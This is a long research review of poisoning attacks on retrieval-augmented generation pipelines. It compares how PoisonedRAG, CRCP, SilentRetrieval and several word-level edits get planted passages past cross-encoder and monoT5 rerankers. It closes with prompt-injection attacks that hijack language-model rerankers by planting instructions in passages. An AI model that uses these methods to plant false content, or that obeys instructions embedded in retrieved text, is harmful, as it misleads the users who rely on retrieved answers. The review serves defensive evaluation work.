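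Attacks that combine gradient-built tokens with a false claim did no worse against rerankers than purely fluent ones. When Zheng and colleagues tested a version of PoisonedRAG with a gradient-built opening against the same BGE reranker, it succeeded in 27.0% of cases on Natural Questions, compared with 24.7% for the plain version. In Nie and colleagues' tests, Joint-GCG kept about a third of its successes, a larger share than either of the attacks that used no gradients.

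This may still be consistent with the idea that rerankers reject optimized text, because the PoisonedRAG variant is only partly noise. The false text after the opening remains readable, and Kumar and Sahaym note that the code starts the gradient search from the target question, so some of the question's words may remain. Such a passage could contain enough relevant text for a reranker to score it well. The results are weak evidence about Zhong's original passages, which contain no answer.

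### Why one test finds 11 points and another 75

The table compares the three tests on Natural Questions.

| Test | Attack | Planted per question | Added to the pipeline | Attack success rate | Relative reduction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qian | SilentRetrieval | 1 | Reranker | 57.5% → 46.8% | 19% |
| Zheng and colleagues | PoisonedRAG | 1 | Reranker | 29.3% → 24.7% | 16% |
| Nie and colleagues | PoisonedRAG | Not stated | Chunking and reranker | 88.2% → 13.3% | 85% |

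The different starting rates are not the main reason for the gap, which is just as striking in relative terms. The kind of passage probably explains some of it. Unlike PoisonedRAG, Qian's attack starts from the retriever's best genuine passage, so a cross-encoder would tend to rank the result highly. But Zheng and colleagues also used PoisonedRAG, and their reranker stopped an even smaller share of attacks. Unless the two groups that used it planted very different versions, the kind of passage can't explain most of the gap.

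The number of planted passages makes the large reduction more surprising. Suppose the attacker plants five, as Zou and colleagues did, and a single survivor is enough to change the answer. For the attack to fail on 85% of questions, the pipeline has to reject all five passages on 85% of questions. If the rejections are independent, it must reject each passage with a probability of

$$0.85^{1/5} \approx 0.97$$

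If the five passages always pass or fail together, a rejection probability of 0.85 is enough. In either case, the pipeline must reject the great majority of passages that the retriever rated highly. Nie and colleagues may have planted fewer than five, but their starting rate of 88% suggests more than one. *Prevented is Not Protected* (Dahal and Xiong, 2026) ran PoisonedRAG on 100 HotpotQA questions with Contriever, five retrieved passages and Llama-3-8B. The attacker's answer appeared in 60 outputs with one planted passage and in 96 with five.

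In Qian's test, scores based on the retrieved passages and on the final answers both fell by about 11 points. The rule for scoring the answers matters more. Dahal and Xiong applied two rules to the same undefended outputs, with one planted passage per question. On HotpotQA, 60 of 100 outputs contained the attacker's answer, but 35 were judged by a language model to endorse it. On Natural Questions, the counts were 64 and 42. Some of the other answers were marked as uncertain, so they were not all safe.

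A similar problem probably inflates the starting rates in the study by Nie and colleagues. Before they added the extra stages, PoisonedRAG succeeded 88.2% of the time with GPT-4o on Natural Questions, while 32.6% of answers contained the correct answer. These figures add up to 120.8%, so if both cover the same questions, at least a fifth of the answers counted as both correct and successful attacks. A stricter judge would have given a lower starting rate and so a smaller drop in percentage points.

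Some apparent attack successes would occur even without the planted claim. In Dahal and Xiong's HotpotQA experiment, at least 13 of the 100 clean outputs must have contained the attacker's answer with no planted passage present, because a cautionary prompt reduced the number of such outputs by 13. Similar cases may account for most of the 15% to 17% success rate that remained for PoisonedRAG on HotpotQA in Nie and colleagues' full pipeline, although the generators were different.

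In Qian's test too, the judge marked some answers, 21.3%, as endorsing the attacker's target even when the planted passages contained no false claim. Subtracting this background rate from both results gives a fall from 36.2% to 25.5%, a reduction of 30% instead of 19%. The correction is rough because the background rate may differ between the two pipelines, but it narrows the gap somewhat.

Pool size, cut-off and competition from genuine passages could widen or narrow the gap further. Zheng and colleagues' small pool and generous cut-off favored the attacker. Qian's success rate fell by 16 points when the collection grew to 21 million passages, so the collection alone can change the result more than a small reranker does. Without *n*, *k* and the number of planted documents for the 75-point result, nobody can calculate how much each difference contributed.

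The tests by Qian and by Zheng and colleagues are more relevant to an operator who already splits documents into short passages and is considering a reranker. They suggest that an ordinary cross-encoder will stop roughly one in five or six attacks that use a single readable passage on the right topic. A reduction of 75 points is plausible mainly where the attacker plants long documents and the operator adds chunking and reranking together.

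## What happens when the attacker also optimizes against the reranker?

Attackers who take the reranker into account regain some or nearly all of the success they lost to it. In Qian's test, tuning passages against the defender's type of reranker recovered about two fifths of the lost success rate. Nie and colleagues' attack succeeded in 89% to 96% of cases with chunking and reranking in place, about as often as without them. Neither paper reports separate results for passages tuned against one reranker and tested on another, so it is still unclear how well such attacks work against an unknown reranker.

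### From one score to a weighted sum

An attack on the retriever alone searches for a passage *a* with the highest similarity to the query. An attack on both stages adds the reranker's score to the quantity it maximizes:

$$\max_{a}\; w_1\,\mathrm{sim}(E(q),E(a)) + w_2\,f(q,a)$$

The weights w₁ and w₂ set how much each model's score counts toward the total. The attacker still tries small changes to the text and keeps those that raise the total. In an invented example, a word change raises the similarity from 0.80 to 0.82 but lowers the reranker's score from 0.90 to 0.60. An attacker who looks only at similarity keeps the change, but one who uses the total rejects it, because with both weights set to 1 the total falls from 1.70 to 1.42.

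A planted passage has to pass both the retriever and the reranker, but in the sum that the attacker optimizes, a very high score at one stage can make up for failing the other. The attacker therefore has to choose the weights well. When Nie and colleagues cut the retriever's weight to a quarter of its default, their attack's success rate, averaged over two generators, fell from 92.7% to 78.7%. The same cut to the reranker's weight lowered it to 45.7%.

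### The four terms of CRCP

Nie and colleagues call their attack Chunk-aware and Rerank-Consistent Poisoning (CRCP). GPT-4o drafts a passage that answers the target question with the attacker's answer. A gradient-based search then replaces tokens in the draft to raise this total:

$$\lambda_1 L_{\mathrm{ret}} + \lambda_2 L_{\mathrm{rr}} + \lambda_3 L_{\mathrm{coh}} - \lambda_4 L_{\mathrm{boundary}}$$

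- The retrieval term, L_ret, is the similarity between the query and the document's chunks, averaged over several ways of cutting the document. It rewards text that the retriever can still find whatever chunk size the operator uses.
- The reranker term, L_rr, is the score that a reranker gives each chunk when it reads the chunk with the query.
- The coherence term, L_coh, averages the similarity between the query's vector and the vector of each token in its context. Despite the name, it doesn't measure whether the text reads well. It rewards chunks that stay close to the question throughout.
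- The boundary term, L_boundary, measures how much a chunk's similarity to the query changes when the cut moves by a random distance. The attack subtracts it, which penalizes text that works only if the cut falls in the right place.

The attacker never sees the victim's model weights or exact chunk settings. In the main version of the attack, the attacker has surrogate models from the same architecture family as the victim's and computes gradients through them. In a fallback version, the attacker can only query a reranker for scores and estimates the gradients from how the scores change. For attackers without a suitable surrogate reranker, the paper proposes using a cross-encoder trained on MS MARCO. It gives no separate results for either fallback.

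The table shows CRCP's success rates with GPT-4o before and after adding chunking and reranking, and the range across all six generators in the full pipeline.

| Dataset | Retriever only, GPT-4o | Full pipeline, GPT-4o | Full pipeline, all generators |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Natural Questions | 92.8% | 92.2% | 91.5–95.9% |
| HotpotQA | 92.6% | 91.8% | 90.1–95.0% |
| MS MARCO | 90.1% | 89.2% | 88.8–91.6% |

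With GPT-4o, the two extra stages together lowered CRCP's success rate by less than one percentage point on each dataset. The same stages had cut PoisonedRAG's success rate on Natural Questions from 88% to 13%. CRCP also reduced the share of GPT-4o's answers on Natural Questions that contained the correct answer, from 45.1% without an attack to 13.6%.

Chunk size affected CRCP more than the extra stages did. The median signal retention rate was 0.95 with 512-character chunks and 0.81 with 128-character chunks, still above the survival threshold of 0.70. On Natural Questions with GPT-4o, the smaller chunks lowered the success rate to between 80% and 85%, depending on the retriever and reranker. The rate fell further, to between 70% and 74%, with *late chunking*, in which the embedding model processes the whole document before the system divides it. Each chunk's vector then also reflects the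 surrounding text, which dilutes the part the attacker tuned.

Nie and colleagues also ran CRCP against four published defenses that work on the retrieved passages or the generator. Its success rate stayed between 65% and 86%.

### How much does the reranker term contribute?

When the researchers removed parts of the attack and ran it again (an ablation), they got the following success rates on Natural Questions with GPT-4o.

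| Terms used | Attack success rate |
| --- | --- |
| All four | 92.19% |
| All except boundary | 61.3% |
| All except reranker | 55.8% |
| All except coherence | 43.4% |
| Retrieval only | 14.2% |

The retrieval-only version does about as badly as the older attacks, which supports the claim that tuning for the retriever is not enough. The paper also calls the reranker term the most important single part, but its own figures contradict this. The attack loses 36 points without the reranker term and 49 without the coherence term. The text gives the losses from removing the coherence and boundary terms as 19 and 11 points, while the table implies 49 and 31.

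The experiments on the weights don't fit the ablation either. With GPT-4o, the attack succeeded in 45.3% of cases when the reranker's weight was cut to a quarter, but in 55.8% when the term was removed entirely. Giving the reranker's score a small weight should not normally make the attack less successful than ignoring the score. The paper also says the success rate stays at 91.5% or more for reranker weights from 1.0 to 3.0, but its table gives an average of 71.6% at 1.0.

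These contradictions make each term's exact contribution uncertain. The terms also depend on one another. The losses from removing them one at a time add up to 116 points, far more than the 78-point gap between the full attack and the retrieval-only version. A passage probably needs several of these properties at once, so the gain can't be divided into fixed shares for each term. The reranker term clearly helps, but the other terms also matter a lot for getting past the reranker.

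### Qian's adaptive test

Qian made a similar change to SilentRetrieval, the attack that edits a genuine passage and adds a false sentence. The new objective adds the cross-encoder's score to the bi-encoder's similarity and subtracts a penalty when the text's perplexity exceeds 50. The objective also rewards words shared with the query when the attack targets hybrid retrieval, because those words help a passage rank well in BM25.

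| Pipeline | Version of the attack | HR@10 | Attack success rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bi-encoder alone | Ordinary | 84.6% | 57.5% |
| Bi-encoder and reranker | Ordinary | 73.2% | 46.8% |
| Bi-encoder and reranker | Adaptive | 79.4% | 51.2% |
| Hybrid and reranker | Ordinary | 67.3% | 41.5% |
| Hybrid and reranker | Adaptive | 71.6% | 44.1% |

The adaptive attack regained 6.2 of the 11.4 points of HR@10 that the reranker had removed, and 4.4 of the 10.7 points of attack success. Against hybrid retrieval with a reranker, it regained only 2.6 of 16.0 points of attack success. Qian attributes this to the greater difficulty of satisfying a bi-encoder, BM25 and a cross-encoder at once, especially within the perplexity limit.

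The conditions favored the attacker, who used a cross-encoder from the same family as the defender's and chose the weights on separate questions to maximize the hit rate under reranking. But Qian ran the adaptive attack only against MiniLM-L6-v2, the smallest of the three rerankers in the study. The two larger rerankers had stopped more of the ordinary attack's passages, and nobody has measured how much an adaptive attacker would regain against them.

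### Why CRCP got through more often

CRCP succeeded in 92% of cases on Natural Questions and Qian's adaptive attack in 51%, but much of that gap was present without a reranker. CRCP kept 99% of the success rate it had without chunking and reranking. Qian's adaptive attack kept 89% of its undefended rate, compared with 81% for the ordinary version. The studies also measure success differently, as Nie and colleagues count answers that match the attacker's target, while Qian has GPT-4 judge whether the answer endorses it.

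The order of steps may explain part of the remaining difference. Qian's attack tunes the edited passage before adding the false sentence, so the search never measures the reranker's score for the finished text. In the OpenAI example, the attacker would tune a paragraph about the company and then add the sentence about Tim Cook, which could lower the score again. CRCP's draft contains the attacker's answer from the start, so its search scores the text that the reranker will receive.

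The perplexity limit may also matter. Qian's search rejects any text with a perplexity above 50, but CRCP has no such limit and can accept an awkward word if it raises the total. CRCP may also have planted more than one document per question, while Qian's attack planted only one.

### Smaller edits, and fluent text with no reranker term

*Reranker Helps, but Not Enough* presents an attack that writes a convincing false document, then makes very small changes that help it past the reranker but keep it readable. According to the paper's lay summary, the attack worked better than existing ones across several datasets, language models and rerankers, and could remain dangerous with a single planted document, which would make it more practical than an attack that needs five. The summary gives no success rates, so the single-document claim can't be compared with Qian's figures. It also doesn't specify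 whether the attacker tuned the text against the defender's reranker or a different one.

Some fluent attacks do well without using a reranker's score. In *Confundo*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to write planted texts. The training rewarded texts that surrogate retrievers scored highly, that made a surrogate generator give the attacker's answer, and that still worked after being cut in two or when the user worded the question differently. On a set of questions about Harry Potter, with one planted text of about 31 words per question, the attack succeeded in 88% of cases, and in 78% after a large BGE reranker was added. AuthChain, another fluent attack, succeeded in 54% of cases before the reranker was added and 55% after.

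This test probably understates what a reranker can do. Hu and colleagues say the effect was small because the order of the passages hardly changes the generated answer, which suggests the reranker mostly rearranged passages that the generator would have received anyway. The paper doesn't report a pool larger than the three passages sent to the generator. If the reranker removed none of the candidates, a planted text only had to be retrieved, and the 78% is weak evidence of whether it could have outranked competing passages.

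### What the reranker still costs the attacker

Access is probably the hardest requirement to meet. The strong results depend on having a reranker to tune against, ideally one like the victim's. Anyone can download MiniLM, monoT5 or the BGE models, but the attacker still has to guess which one a system uses. An attacker who relies on reranker scores needs a service that reveals them, and a typical RAG system shows users only an answer, perhaps with sources.

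Estimating gradients from scores would also take many queries. Nie and colleagues don't report how many their method needs, but for a 100-token passage with ten possible replacements at each position, trying every replacement once takes 1,000 reranker calls, and the search repeats this step many times. An attacker can make these calls unnoticed on a surrogate they run themselves, but calls to someone else's service cost money and may attract attention.

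Computing time is a smaller obstacle. Adding the cross-encoder in Qian's test raised the time needed to prepare each document from 15 to 42 minutes, or to 51 minutes with hybrid retrieval. An extra half hour will hardly stop someone who wants to change the answer to one question. But preparing one document for each of Qian's 3,452 questions, one after another, would take about 101 days instead of 36.

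The attacker could also spend less time on each document. Hu and colleagues train their text generator in advance and can then use it for many different questions without a new search for each one. They trained it without a reranker, but a reranker's score could in principle be part of the reward.

Planting three ordinary documents per question may work better than planting one adaptive document, and either takes about 45 minutes to prepare. Without a reranker, three of Qian's ordinary documents per question raised the attack success rate from 57.5% to 69.2%. Qian didn't test three documents against a reranker, and extra documents give a moderator more to find, so this comparison is only suggestive.

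Tuning against the reranker made the passages only slightly less readable in Qian's test. Average perplexity rose from 32.4 to 34.8, or to 35.7 against the hybrid pipeline. About 5% of genuine passages were above 48.6, so the adaptive passages were still well within the normal range. Staying within that range still limits the attacker. In tests without a reranker, tightening the perplexity limit from 50 to 30 lowered HR@10 by 8.3 points, while relaxing it to 80 raised HR@10 by 3.3.

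Perplexity is only a rough guide to whether a person would notice something odd. Ten annotators flagged 14.7% of the ordinary SilentRetrieval passages as suspicious, compared with 7.3% of genuine ones. With 150 passages of each kind, this difference could be due to chance. Qian did not repeat the ratings for the adaptive passages. Nie and colleagues call CRCP's passages highly fluent but report neither perplexity nor human ratings. One example from Hu and colleagues scores well on perplexity but makes the same claim three times in a row, which a careful reader might find strange.

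The attacker also has to predict how the question will be worded. A cross-encoder scores each passage against the user's exact query, so a passage tuned for one phrasing may score lower for another. Even without a reranker, 32.3% of the successful attacks in Qian's main test failed when the question was rephrased. CRCP is meant to address this by tuning for several versions of a question, but Nie and colleagues give no separate results for rephrased queries. Hu and colleagues, who also tested without a reranker, limited the loss to 7% by training on several phrasings, while the older attacks lost a further 40% to 50%.

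### Does an unknown or changed reranker restore protection?

Nie and colleagues say that passages tuned against one reranker transfer well to others of the same architecture class, but the table they cite is the ablation described above and contains no transfer results. Another table gives success rates against two rerankers, monoT5 and a BGE reranker. On Natural Questions, with 512-character chunks and GPT-4o, both rates were between 89% and 94%. This would be strong evidence of transfer if the same passages had worked against both rerankers, but Nie and colleagues don't say whether the attacker reused passages or tuned a new set for each.

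Results for retrievers suggest that part of the advantage might carry over to rerankers the attacker did not optimize against. Qian's passages still reached the top ten for most questions on retrievers they had not been tuned for. Hu and colleagues trained against three retrievers at once, which raised success both on those three and on others. An attacker could try the same approach with several downloadable rerankers, but none of these studies reports testing it.

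Even if tuning didn't transfer at all, changing the reranker would mainly remove the advantage gained from tuning. In Qian's test, the attack's success rate might fall by 4.4 points, from 51.2% to about 46.8%, the rate without tuning for a reranker. CRCP's success rate might fall by 36 points, which is substantial, but the version without a reranker term still succeeded in 55.8% of cases, if the ablation is reliable. These estimates assume that tuning against the wrong reranker doesn't make a passage less effective than one not tuned for any reranker. It might, in which case changing the reranker would give more protection than estimated here.

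An operator can easily change the reranker, because a cross-encoder uses no stored vectors. Passages that an attacker planted earlier may not have been tuned against the new one. To measure how much switching helps, researchers would need to tune passages against one reranker and test them on several others, with untuned passages for comparison. They would also need to test passages tuned against several rerankers at once, because an attacker who expects the operator to switch would probably prepare those.

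## What edits to a passage mislead cross-encoders?

Simple edits can mislead a cross-encoder even though it reads the query and the passage together. Adding a few words can lift an irrelevant passage many places, and writing the query into a random passage often puts it in the top five. But most published attack success rates count any rise in rank as a success, even from 60th place to 59th, so they overstate the risk to a RAG system that passes only the top five or ten passages to its language model.

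### The attacks of 2022

Wang, Lyu and Anand (2022), in *BERT Rankers are Brittle*, attacked a BERT cross-encoder with full access to its parameters. They took passages from the lower half of a list of 100 and used the model's gradients to find the tokens *x* that raised the score most when added to the passage *d*:

$$\max_{x}\; f(q, d \odot x)$$

Three tokens at the start of an MS MARCO passage moved it, on average, from below 50th place into the top three. The method also works in reverse, with three other tokens moving passages from the top half of the list to between 94th and 100th place. An attacker who can edit genuine pages, for example on a wiki, could use this to push down passages that compete with a planted one.

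About half of the promoting tokens were words from the query, as expected if the model matches words. Others were unrelated to the query. "Tornadoes" and "hurricane" promoted documents for many unrelated queries, and "acceptable" demoted them. Wang and colleagues also looked for a single set of five tokens that would work on a whole collection of web queries. The set they found for promotion included "earthquakes", "childbirth" and "Wikipedia". Shared sets had less effect than tokens chosen for each query, but they would let an attacker prepare a passage without knowing the question. Wang and colleagues don't explain why these words work. The words are neither frequent in the collection nor strongly associated with the relevance labels.

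*PRADA* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) assumes a weaker attacker, who sees only the order in which the victim ranks its results. The attacker trains a surrogate BERT model on those rankings, treating each first-place result as relevant and the rest as irrelevant. The surrogate's gradients show which words of the target passage matter most. The attacker then swaps these words for synonyms one at a time, keeping a swap only if the victim ranks the new text higher.

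The attack targeted texts ranked between 11th and 100th. It raised the rank of 91.4% of passages by changing 7.8% of the words, or four to five words in a passage of average length. It raised 96.7% of full documents by changing 4.0% of the words. In one example, a page about Japan's government rose from 60th place to 35th. Annotators judged 85% of the edited documents to be unaltered, compared with 88% of the originals.

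The surrogate contributed less to the attack's success than trial and error did. When Wu and colleagues replaced the surrogate's gradient direction with a random one, success on passages fell only from 91.4% to 90.2%. When they removed the step that selects synonyms and checks each one against the victim's ranking, success fell to 47.8%. That check requires seeing the ranking, which a typical RAG system doesn't show its users.

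Liu, Kang and colleagues (2022), in *Order-Disorder*, used the victim's rankings to build a closer copy. They sampled about 2.7 million triples, each containing a query, a passage and another passage that the victim had ranked lower, and trained a BERT model to reproduce the order. The copy of MiniLM agreed with the original on 77% of the top ten. The attack used the copy to write six words for the front of a passage, constrained to be fluent and consistent with the text that followed.

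For each query, the targets were the five lowest-ranked of 1,000 passages. The six words raised the rank of 94% of them with a large BERT reranker and 92% with MiniLM, but only 7% and 5% reached the top 20. Without the constraints, 25% and 17% reached the top 20, but annotators found only 12% of the unconstrained passages normal, compared with 70% of the constrained ones.

This study also tested text tuned on a copy of one reranker against a different reranker, which the later work of Qian and of Nie and colleagues did not do. Not knowing the target reranker weakened the attack on MiniLM considerably but had almost no effect on the attack on the large BERT model. Text tuned on a copy of the large BERT model put 0.6% of passages in MiniLM's top 20, compared with 4.6% for text tuned on a copy of MiniLM. Against the large BERT model, the figures were 7.0% for text tuned on the MiniLM copy and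 7.2% for text tuned on the BERT copy.

### A single word

Karmakar, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *One Word is Enough*, reduced the edit to one word, which they call the *query center*. They represent each word of the query as a vector, take the average, and choose the vocabulary word *w* whose vector is closest to it:

$$\mathbf{v}(q) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\mathbf{v}(q_i), \qquad w^{\star} = \arg\max_{w}\,\cos\big(\mathbf{v}(w), \mathbf{v}(q)\big)$$

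Here *m* is the number of query words that have a vector. The search covers the whole vocabulary, so the chosen word doesn't have to appear in the query.

The simplest version of the attack inserts this word at the start of the passage. A second version replaces the most similar word in the passage with it. The third uses the reranker's gradients to find 20 influential positions, tries the word in each, and keeps the position that gives the highest score. An attacker needs to know the query for all three, but needs access to the reranker only for the third.

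The experiments used the 2019 and 2020 queries of the TREC Deep Learning track, with the top 100 BM25 results as candidates. An attempt counted as successful if the edited passage ranked higher than the original.

| Version | BERT, 2019 | BERT, 2020 | monoT5, 2019 | monoT5, 2020 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Insert at the start | 56.6% | 44.2% | 57.5% | 50.2% |
| Replace a similar word | 38.1% | 30.9% | 53.8% | 45.5% |
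| Insert where gradients suggest | 91.0% | 87.1% | 65.2% | 59.5% |

The paper's headline figure of 91% applies only to BERT, and only when the attacker has the model's gradients. Against monoT5, the same method never exceeded 65%. The edit is one well-placed word, which makes up no more than 1.5% of a passage's tokens on average. PRADA, with the same access to the models, made larger edits and was only slightly more successful. On the 2019 queries, it changed 12% of the tokens to raise 97% of passages against BERT, and 10% to raise 70% against monoT5.

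However, the rise was modest, averaging 13 places in the 91% result. Passages between about 40th and 80th place were the easiest to move. Karmakar and colleagues point out that such a rise could matter in a system that trims its candidates in several stages. In a system with one reranker and a cut-off of ten, a passage that climbs from 60th to 47th still doesn't reach the generator.

### Adding the query, or adding a sentence

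Tamber and Lin (2025), in *Illusions of Relevance*, measured how often a planted passage reaches the top five. In one attack, they wrote the query into a random passage. In another, they added a random sentence from elsewhere in MS MARCO to a relevant passage. Neither attack requires access to the reranker's parameters.

The tests covered five bi-encoders, four rerankers and two language models acting as relevance judges, which rate a passage from 0 to 3. For the bi-encoders and rerankers, the table shows how often a planted passage reached the top five, as a range from the least to the most affected model. For the judges, it shows how often they gave the passage a 3.

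| Edit | Bi-encoders, top 5 | Rerankers, top 5 | GPT-4o, score of 3 | Llama 3.1 8B, score of 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Query once, at the start of a random passage | 0.0–18.4% | 8.5–36.9% | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| Query three times, at the start | 34.0–46.8% | 42.5–61.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| Random sentence at the start of a relevant passage | 33.2–66.4% | 42.1–74.4% | 53.2% | 22.6% |
| Random sentence at the end | 53.8–83.9% | 88.0–97.3% | 30.6% | 17.6% |

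**Retrievers.** The two columns can't show which kind of model is easier to fool. The bi-encoders look more robust than the rerankers, but the planted passage had to compete with all 8.8 million passages in their test and with only 100 BM25 results in the rerankers' test. With the bi-encoders, one copy of the query rarely got a random passage into the top five, except with a version of E5 trained without labeled data. Three copies did so at least a third of the time with every model.

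Adding one copy of the query to the start of a random passage put that passage in the MiniLM reranker's top five in 37% of attempts, and in first place in 13%. Adding the copy to the end put the passage in the top five in 15% of attempts. These results fit the word-matching process that Lu and colleagues traced in a small cross-encoder. PoisonedRAG's passages open with the question and then answer it, so they should rank higher than random passages with the query added.

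Tamber and Lin also inserted the query into strings of random words. With one copy at the start, the large version of monoT5 ranked these strings in its top five 45% of the time, compared with 26% for ordinary random passages. The base version of monoT5 and a related reranker, RankT5, also ranked the scrambled text higher, while MiniLM ranked the two about equally. This is evidence against the idea that rerankers reject text for being incoherent. Random tokens without the query's words may still score badly, but that would be because they don't match the query.

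The sentence attack starts from the passage the model ranked highest, so the edited version can lose some of its score and still stay in the top five. It seldom came first, presumably because it had to beat the unedited original. Passages that GPT-4o wrote to answer the query came first more often. Those with 100 words and a random sentence at the start ranked first in 25% to 54% of attempts, depending on the reranker. An attacker therefore doesn't need a genuine passage to copy.

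The content of the added sentence made little difference to the scores. All four rerankers placed passages with a potentially hateful sentence in the top five at least as often as passages with an ordinary sentence of similar length. A false sentence about the query's topic would probably lower the score even less than these unrelated sentences did, although the study didn't test this.

**Language-model judges.** The repeated query almost never misled GPT-4o. However, GPT-4o gave the top score to more than half of the relevant passages that opened with an unrelated sentence, and it rated 98% of them 2 or higher. The unrelated sentence is the problem for a RAG system, because the generator will read it. As judgments of relevance alone, the high scores are arguably correct, since a passage with a stray sentence can still answer the question.

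The judges' results apply only partly to language-model rerankers. A judge rates each passage separately on a four-point scale, so many genuine passages may tie with the planted one. Tamber and Lin did not test pairwise or listwise rerankers, which compare passages directly.

### Why monoT5 responds to words from its own template

monoT5 receives its input as one continuous text. The word "Query" and a colon introduce the query, "Document" introduces the passage, and "Relevant" followed by a colon comes last, just before the model's "true" or "false". Nothing but wording separates the template from the passage, and every word can influence every other. If the passage itself contains a word from the template, the model may treat it as part of the form it has to complete.

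Parry, Fröbe and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Adversarial Attacks on Sequence-to-Sequence Relevance Models*, tested this by adding such words to passages up to five times. The attacker must know the template but doesn't need the query or the model's parameters. The table shows the average number of places passages gained in a list of 1,000 on the 2019 queries. The word was repeated five times at the start of the passage, except in results marked with an asterisk, where it was added once at a random position.

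| Added word | monoT5 small | monoT5 base | monoT5 large | monoT5 3B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "relevant" with a colon | +12.8 | +63.6 | +14.8 | −4.3* |
| "information" with a colon | +111.7 | +57.4 | −4.3* | +6.2 (three times) |

The results give little support to two explanations that seemed plausible beforehand: that the model's output follows a passage's claim to be relevant, or that repeating "true" makes the model more likely to output that word. Adding "true" on its own moved passages by only about one place in the small model. In the base model, passages gained 47 places with "relevant: false" and 31 with "relevant: true", but "relevant: false" should have lowered their rank if the output followed the passage's claim.

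The success of "information" suggests that a word's form matters more than its meaning. The word isn't in the template, but followed by a colon it looks like one of the template's labels. Parry and colleagues found that these control words had no such effect on rerankers outside the T5 family, and they conclude that the structure of the prompt significantly influences the ranking. Structure doesn't explain everything, though, since the largest version resisted "relevant" but moved passages up 42 places for "important", a plain word with no colon.

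Adding "relevant" also raised passages in the ranking of Electra, a cross-encoder with no words in its template, though by less than with monoT5. Electra may have learned from its training data to associate the word with relevance. Added words almost always had the most effect on monoT5 at the start of a passage, and generally had the most effect on the BERT-type models at the end. Wang and colleagues had found that BERT was most sensitive to changes at the start of a document, so the most effective position may depend on the words as well as the model.

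These words are not commands to the model, unlike the instructions that attackers use against generative rerankers. When Parry and colleagues used language models to work the template words into natural-sounding rewrites, the gain shrank to at most about three places for the three smaller versions of monoT5.

### A rise in rank or a place in the top k

An edit can raise a passage in the ranking without bringing it into the top *k*, and only the top *k* passages reach the generator. The table compares the studies on both measures. The results for Karmakar and colleagues are from the gradient version of the attack.

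| Study | Edit | Starting place | Rose at all | Reached the top |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wang and colleagues | 3 tokens | Below 50th of 100 | Not reported | Top 3, on average |
| Wu and colleagues | 4–5 words in a passage | 11th to 100th | 91% | Not reported |
| Liu, Kang and colleagues | 6 words | Last five of 1,000 | 92–94% | Top 20: 5–7% |
| Karmakar and colleagues | 1 word | In a list of 100 | 59–91% | Not reported |
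| Tamber and Lin | Query, one to three times | New passage | Does not apply | Top 5: 9–61% |

The two measures differed by more than a factor of ten in *Order-Disorder*, a hard test for the attacker because the passages started at the very bottom of the ranking. But PRADA's example, which rose from 60th place to 35th, would also be a full success on the first measure and a failure on the second at any usual cut-off.

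A rise in rank can also happen by chance. As a baseline, Wu and colleagues replaced the first 50 words of each document with random words, and 66% of the documents rose. On short passages, replacing 20 words at random raised only 9% to 21% of them. The chance rate seems to depend heavily on text length and the kind of edit. In Karmakar and colleagues' tests, inserting the query center at the start succeeded 44% to 57% of the time. They report no test with a random word, so it is hard to tell how much of that success comes from the choice of word.

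In their survey, Liu and colleagues argue that robustness should be judged on the top *K* results, because users rarely look further down. They define a ranking model as robust if an attack changes its average quality over the top *K* by no more than a set tolerance δ. A passage that moves from 60th to 35th place rightly has no effect on this measure. But the average is less suited to retrieval poisoning, because an attacker who plants one false passage for one question barely changes a score computed over hundreds of queries. The share of planted passages that reach the top *k* is more useful. Of the studies that introduced these attacks, only *Order-Disorder* and *Illusions of Relevance* report something close to it.

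### The missing first stage

None of these attacks had to get a passage through a first-stage retriever and then a reranker. Five of the six studies edited passages already in the candidate list and reran only the reranker. Tamber and Lin tested retrievers and rerankers separately and don't report how often the same planted passage succeeded with both.

Some of the edits could push a passage out of the pool before the reranker reads it. In tests by Parry and colleagues, template words never helped a passage in BM25, because they make it longer without matching the query. PRADA's synonyms could have a similar effect if they replace words that appear in the query. A passage near the top of the pool could lose a few places and stay in it, but one near the bottom might drop out.

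Writing the query into the passage is the edit most likely to survive both retrieval and reranking, since it raised scores with both bi-encoders and rerankers. But the reranker results come from tests where the edited passages competed with BM25 candidates. A stronger retriever would probably supply better genuine passages and make the top five harder to reach. Qian and Nie and colleagues did send their planted passages through both stages, so their results better show how often an attack reaches the generator.

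## Can instructions inside a passage take over a language-model reranker?

Instructions inside a passage can often take over a language-model reranker. In 96% to 100% of pairwise and setwise trials, a few lines of added text made GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, choose a passage it had just rejected. Most other general-purpose language models were nearly as easy to redirect, with the main exception of Flan-T5, an older model family. These trials used groups of two or four passages. The tests on full lists let the attacker alter every irrelevant passage at once, so they don't show how high a single planted passage would rank.

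### Why a reranker may obey a passage

A BERT cross-encoder outputs only a score and is not trained to follow instructions. A general-purpose language model can rank passages without extra training because its developers trained it to follow the instructions in its prompt. Its reranking prompt combines the operator's request, the user's question and the candidate passages in one stream of text. If a passage also contains an instruction, the model has to recognize that it should not follow it.

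Chat formats label parts of the prompt by role, usually "system" for the operator and "user" for the person asking, but these labels don't always separate the passages from the instructions. In the listwise set-up of *Can It Reach the Generator?*, both the passages and the ranking request are in user messages. The template in *Qwen3-VL-Embedding and Qwen3-VL-Reranker* (2026) puts a general request in the system message, but the user message contains the passage, the question and a more specific instruction.

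*The Ranking Blind Spot* (Qian, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a separate paper from Qian's SilentRetrieval, attributes the attacks' success to two weaknesses. In *boundary confusion*, the model fails to separate a document's content from instructions, and in *priority confusion*, it drops the operator's criteria when other instructions conflict with them. If the passage about Tim Cook running OpenAI ended with a note telling the ranking model what to do, a model with boundary confusion wouldn't treat the note as part of the passage, while one with priority confusion might recognize that it was and follow it anyway. The experiments measured only how often the attacks worked, so they can't distinguish between these two explanations.

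### Replacing the task or redefining relevance

Qian and colleagues designed two attacks. The first, *decision objective hijacking*, injects text that instructs the model to ignore relevance and instead do a simpler task whose answer is always the attacker's passage. The attacker needs to know the ranking mode because the text has to fit the kind of answer the operator's software expects, such as the letter of one of two passages.

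The second attack, *decision criteria hijacking*, keeps the ranking task but redefines relevance so that the attacker's passage counts as the most relevant. Qian and colleagues consider it the more practical threat because it works in any ranking mode without changes.

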